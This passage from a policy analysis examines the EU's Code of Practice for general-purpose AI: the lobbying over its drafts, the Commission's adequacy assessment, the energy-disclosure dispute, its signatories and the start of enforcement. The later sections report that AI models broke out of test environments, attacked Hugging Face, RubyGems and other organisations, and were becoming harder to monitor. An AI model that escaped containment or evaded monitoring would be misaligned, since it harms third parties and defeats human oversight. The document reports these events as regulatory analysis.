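The critics' best-known example is discrimination. The second draft put "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that providers had to assess. In papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for it to become optional. In the third draft, the Chairs moved it to a list of risks for "potential consideration". Working Group 2 handled the list of risks, but the change also affected Working Group 3, because the Code does not require a provider to mitigate a risk that it never selects.

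So there is a documented request and a matching change, but the cause is less clear because the Chairs gave their own reasons. According to the draft, as quoted in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) by the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT), such risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), CDT and other groups responded to further arguments for the change, including that these risks arise more clearly in finished products than in models. Google had made a similar point in February, when it asked for a list limited to risks that providers can effectively mitigate "at the model level".

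Another argument came from the Chairs' published explainer, in which they wrote of making compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The letter's signatories objected that only one of those frameworks seriously tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. The explainer is good evidence that industry practice shaped the draft, but the frameworks were public, so the Chairs could have relied on them without holding any provider workshops.

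The match is even closer on copyright. In its February paper, Google asked that checks on datasets acquired from others "be subject to 'reasonable efforts'". Three weeks later, the third draft replaced "copyright due diligence" on such datasets with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Google got roughly what it wanted, which makes its influence plausible but does not prove it, because the phrase is common in contracts and legislation, and Peukert had heard from both technology companies and rightsholders in the meantime.

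Corporate Europe Observatory's other copyright example is weaker. A prohibition on infringing uses of a model became a promise of reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output, but the two groups quote no company request for that change. Their broader claim, that obligations became encouragements between the second and third drafts, is not true of every rule. The rules on protecting model weights, for example, became stricter in some respects.

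None of these examples shows that the workshops changed the outcome. The lobby papers went to national governments, and companies could make the same requests in written comments, as any participant could. The companies' influence may have come from their threat not to sign, which would have worked without the workshops.

The changes after the third draft are just as hard to attribute. Frank's slides include a list of "stakeholder feedback addressed" that seems to reproduce the Chairs' presentation at the closing event. According to the list, public transparency was reduced because the Act does not require it, which was also Google's argument. The list also mentions an "outcome-orientated framing" for security and the removal of references to other standards, which is the closest there is to a public explanation for dropping the SL3 benchmark. But the final Code kept independent external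 evaluation "under certain circumstances", despite the industry's objections, and made open-ended identification of risks mandatory. Bruna Martins dos Santos of WITNESS, the human rights group that published *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, called the final version more balanced than the drafts, though she thought it put private-sector interests first.

The workshop minutes might not settle the matter even if the Office released them, because under Chatham House rules they should not identify who made a request. The Chairs cannot easily provide that information either, because they signed declarations that bar them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the Office's permission. Written comments on the second draft would be more useful, particularly if they show who else asked for the same changes.

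## Assessing the finished Code and supervising its signatories

The Chairs delivered the Code on 10 July 2025, and the duties it explains took effect on 2 August. In the three weeks between, the AI Office and the AI Board had to judge whether the text was adequate. The Office invited providers to sign while the assessment was still open, and the European Commission announced that the list of signatories would be published on 1 August.

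### The adequacy assessment

The Commission published its opinion that same day. It found that the Code "adequately covers" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The Commission credited the Code with clear objectives and practical tools, such as the form for documenting a model and the appendices on types of risk. It also noted that the Code has no performance indicators, which the Chairs had dropped in the third draft, but accepted this because it thought the reporting commitments were adequate for the time being.

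The AI Board also found the Code adequate on 1 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The Commission and the Board had to apply the same legal test, so the Board's finding mainly added the Member States' agreement.

The timing made a negative finding difficult, because companies would have had new duties the next day and no recognised way to show that they met them. Under the opinion, the Commission can still reassess the Code, and it expects the Office to coordinate an update at least every two years.

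### The energy complaint

Annex XI of the Act requires a provider's technical documentation to include the model's "known or estimated energy consumption", as Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* explains. The Code lets companies leave the figure out in some circumstances. On 29 July 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, called this a loophole and urged the Commission to fix it in the adequacy assessment, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*.

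The Commission kept the exemption. It told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend the text as he had suggested. He then complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that the exemption violates the binding text of the Act and makes the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

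The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened inquiry 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). She asked the Commission to answer the point about energy and to explain why it believed it had no power to assess individual elements of the Code (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

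The Commission is right that it could not rewrite the Code, because Article 56 gives it no power to amend a text that others drafted. Its argument for judging the Code only as a whole is much weaker. The test was whether the Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which include documenting energy use, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge that without looking at the parts. The Commission's own opinion examined a specific part when it discussed the missing performance indicators. The Commission could at least have added a reservation that the exemption does not release companies from Annex XI. The case for the exemption is also weak, because a company that has not measured its energy use may give an estimate.

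Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission approve the Code by implementing act, and Anjinho asked how the Commission would decide on this. The Council gave its final approval to the simplified AI rules in June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The resulting amendment abolished the approval power from 27 July, which made the question moot while the inquiry was still open.

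Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October and encouraged the Commission to deliver what the Act intends on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). Her conclusions do not bind the Commission, so the exemption stands until a revision of the Code removes it. The Commission has meanwhile ordered a study on how to measure AI's energy use. According to Digital Watch, the study will feed into a measurement framework for the Act's energy objectives and possibly a label for energy use and emissions. Better measurement would make it harder for companies to say they lack the data, but it would not change the Code's wording.

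### What signing changes

The first list had 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed, but Meta did not, as it had announced. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The European Commission states in its FAQ that a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of the Code for the duties that chapter covers. xAI therefore had to show in another way that it met the transparency and copyright rules.

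The main benefit of signing is that the European Commission said it would focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, which would give them "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden". Signing may also reduce a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code into account when it sets the amount.

For a non-signatory, the official has to understand the company's own method before deciding whether it is good enough. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such companies compare their measures with the Code's in a gap analysis, so a company that rejects the Code may still have to explain its compliance by reference to it. The Commission also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office will know less about how they comply.

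Signatories also have a standing forum, the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The European Commission describes the forum's purpose as "a coherent application of the Code". Membership is optional, but most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. As in the provider workshops, companies discuss with the Office what the text requires, and other participants in the drafting have no seat. The Commission publishes the Taskforce's members and rules of procedure, which is more than it published for the workshops.

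Civil society is represented in a different body, the Advisory Forum, which advises on the whole Act. In November 2026 the Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of its two co-chairs, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). CDT had criticised the third draft of the Code. The Office briefed the Forum on its enforcement work at the same meeting, but the Forum does not settle how particular measures in the Code apply.

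The Commission has also begun to publish detailed readings of the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers Commitment 8, under which providers must decide who in the company oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. It interprets the commitment from its wording, context and purpose, much as a lawyer would interpret a statute, and ends with a checklist for companies. The Chairs chose the Code's wording, but documents like this one and discussions in the Taskforce will influence how companies interpret it.

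### The timetable and the powers

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers began for new models. For models already on the market when the duties started, its powers begin on 2 August 2027, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains. The later date matters less each month because the leading companies replace their models quickly.

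| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information from a provider | Yes, since August 2026 |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and demand access to it | None |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

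The Commission can evaluate a model if the information it has received is insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risk. It can order a company to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also fine a company for breaking the Act's rules or for obstructing supervision, for instance by giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

### The first requests

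The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative, but he thinks the requests show that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

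Commissioner Henna Virkkunen described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies protect their models and infrastructure, especially how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

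Working Group 3 covered much of this. Because the final Code lets each provider set its own security goal, the Office has to ask how well a company protects its model weights. The August requests were the first that it could compel companies to answer.

More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Virkkunen said these companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

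The Commission has not published a list of recipients, and Virkkunen confirmed only that they included some developers of the most advanced models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 others. The article gives no source for the names and seems to treat the safety and copyright requests as one batch, so its list is weak evidence.

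Virkkunen also said that some providers received no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them in recent months. This suggests that a company can avoid a formal request by cooperating informally. It also means that the Office may still have concerns about a provider that received no request.

If a company does not answer the first request, the Commission can send a second, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one. The word "simple" in the title probably refers to the first request.

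### The Hugging Face incident and what followed

The requests came after OpenAI and Anthropic reported security incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

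The Commission does not appear to have answered Benifei directly. OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office under the Act, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It is unclear whether the report arrived before the blog post. If it did, Benifei was wrong about the Office, though not necessarily about the Parliament and the public. The AI Office had no enforcement powers in July, so it could not have compelled OpenAI to explain itself.

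His complaint fits two other incidents better. Both happened in May, before the Hugging Face breach, but became known only in September. In one, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum. In the other, according to independent security researchers, agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

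A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems. Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German website incident. Euractiv wrote that it had not, but The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) paraphrased Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Regnier may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

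Companies must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly. A narrow reading is convenient for a company, and the Office can challenge it only if someone else reports the incident. In early September the Commission warned developers to take incident reporting seriously.

In October, Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the Office had sent requests for information, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog summary of that report, said the Office had found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. The topics Virkkunen listed in Dublin match those she had described in August,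 so some of these requests may have been the earlier ones.

By November, the questions were more specific. A Commission spokesperson, cited in Uuk's summary of the press coverage, said that the Commission had asked the two companies:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

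According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. On the record, a spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

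### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Any case would face a legal obstacle because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, and Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. Huxiu argues that this is a structural gap in the Act, because its duties depend on a company placing a model on the market and the models that escaped were not meant for release.

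The Commission can reasonably answer that the exemption for research does not excuse a provider from managing risks from its internal research. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models, as well as from their release and use. OpenAI and Anthropic are already providers because they sell other models in the EU. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

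The weak point is the link between the released and unreleased models. If the law treats each model separately, a company's duties for a released model do not establish any duties for an unreleased one. OpenAI's decision to report the Hugging Face breach under the Act suggests that it saw at least some chance that the rules applied, but a cautious company might report an incident without conceding that they did. The companies' signatures do not settle the question either, because the Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to models that it excludes.

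### Whether the Office can check the answers

Even a complete reply to a request gives the Office only the company's own account. The Chairs warned in 2025 that the Office had too few staff, and it has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support the testing and evaluation of models. In an open letter from November 2026, three policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the Office needs more capacity for this work. According to Uuk's summary, they point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations, and ask the EU to build the means to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. They also call on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary.

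The letter's signatories want tougher enforcement, but the events of 2026 support their point about verification. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the most serious breaches themselves, and outside researchers exposed the RubyGems incident. There is no public sign that the Office discovered any of these incidents through its own testing.

The AI Office has opened three new channels that may bring it more information from outside. One is a complaint tool for the public. Another lets companies that build on other firms' models complain about poor documentation, copyright policies or security. The third is a confidential tool for people who work with AI providers and want to report violations. It could matter most for unreleased models, since employees may be the only people outside management who know that something has gone wrong. A tip could help the Office decide where to look, but the Office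 would still need people able to examine the model.
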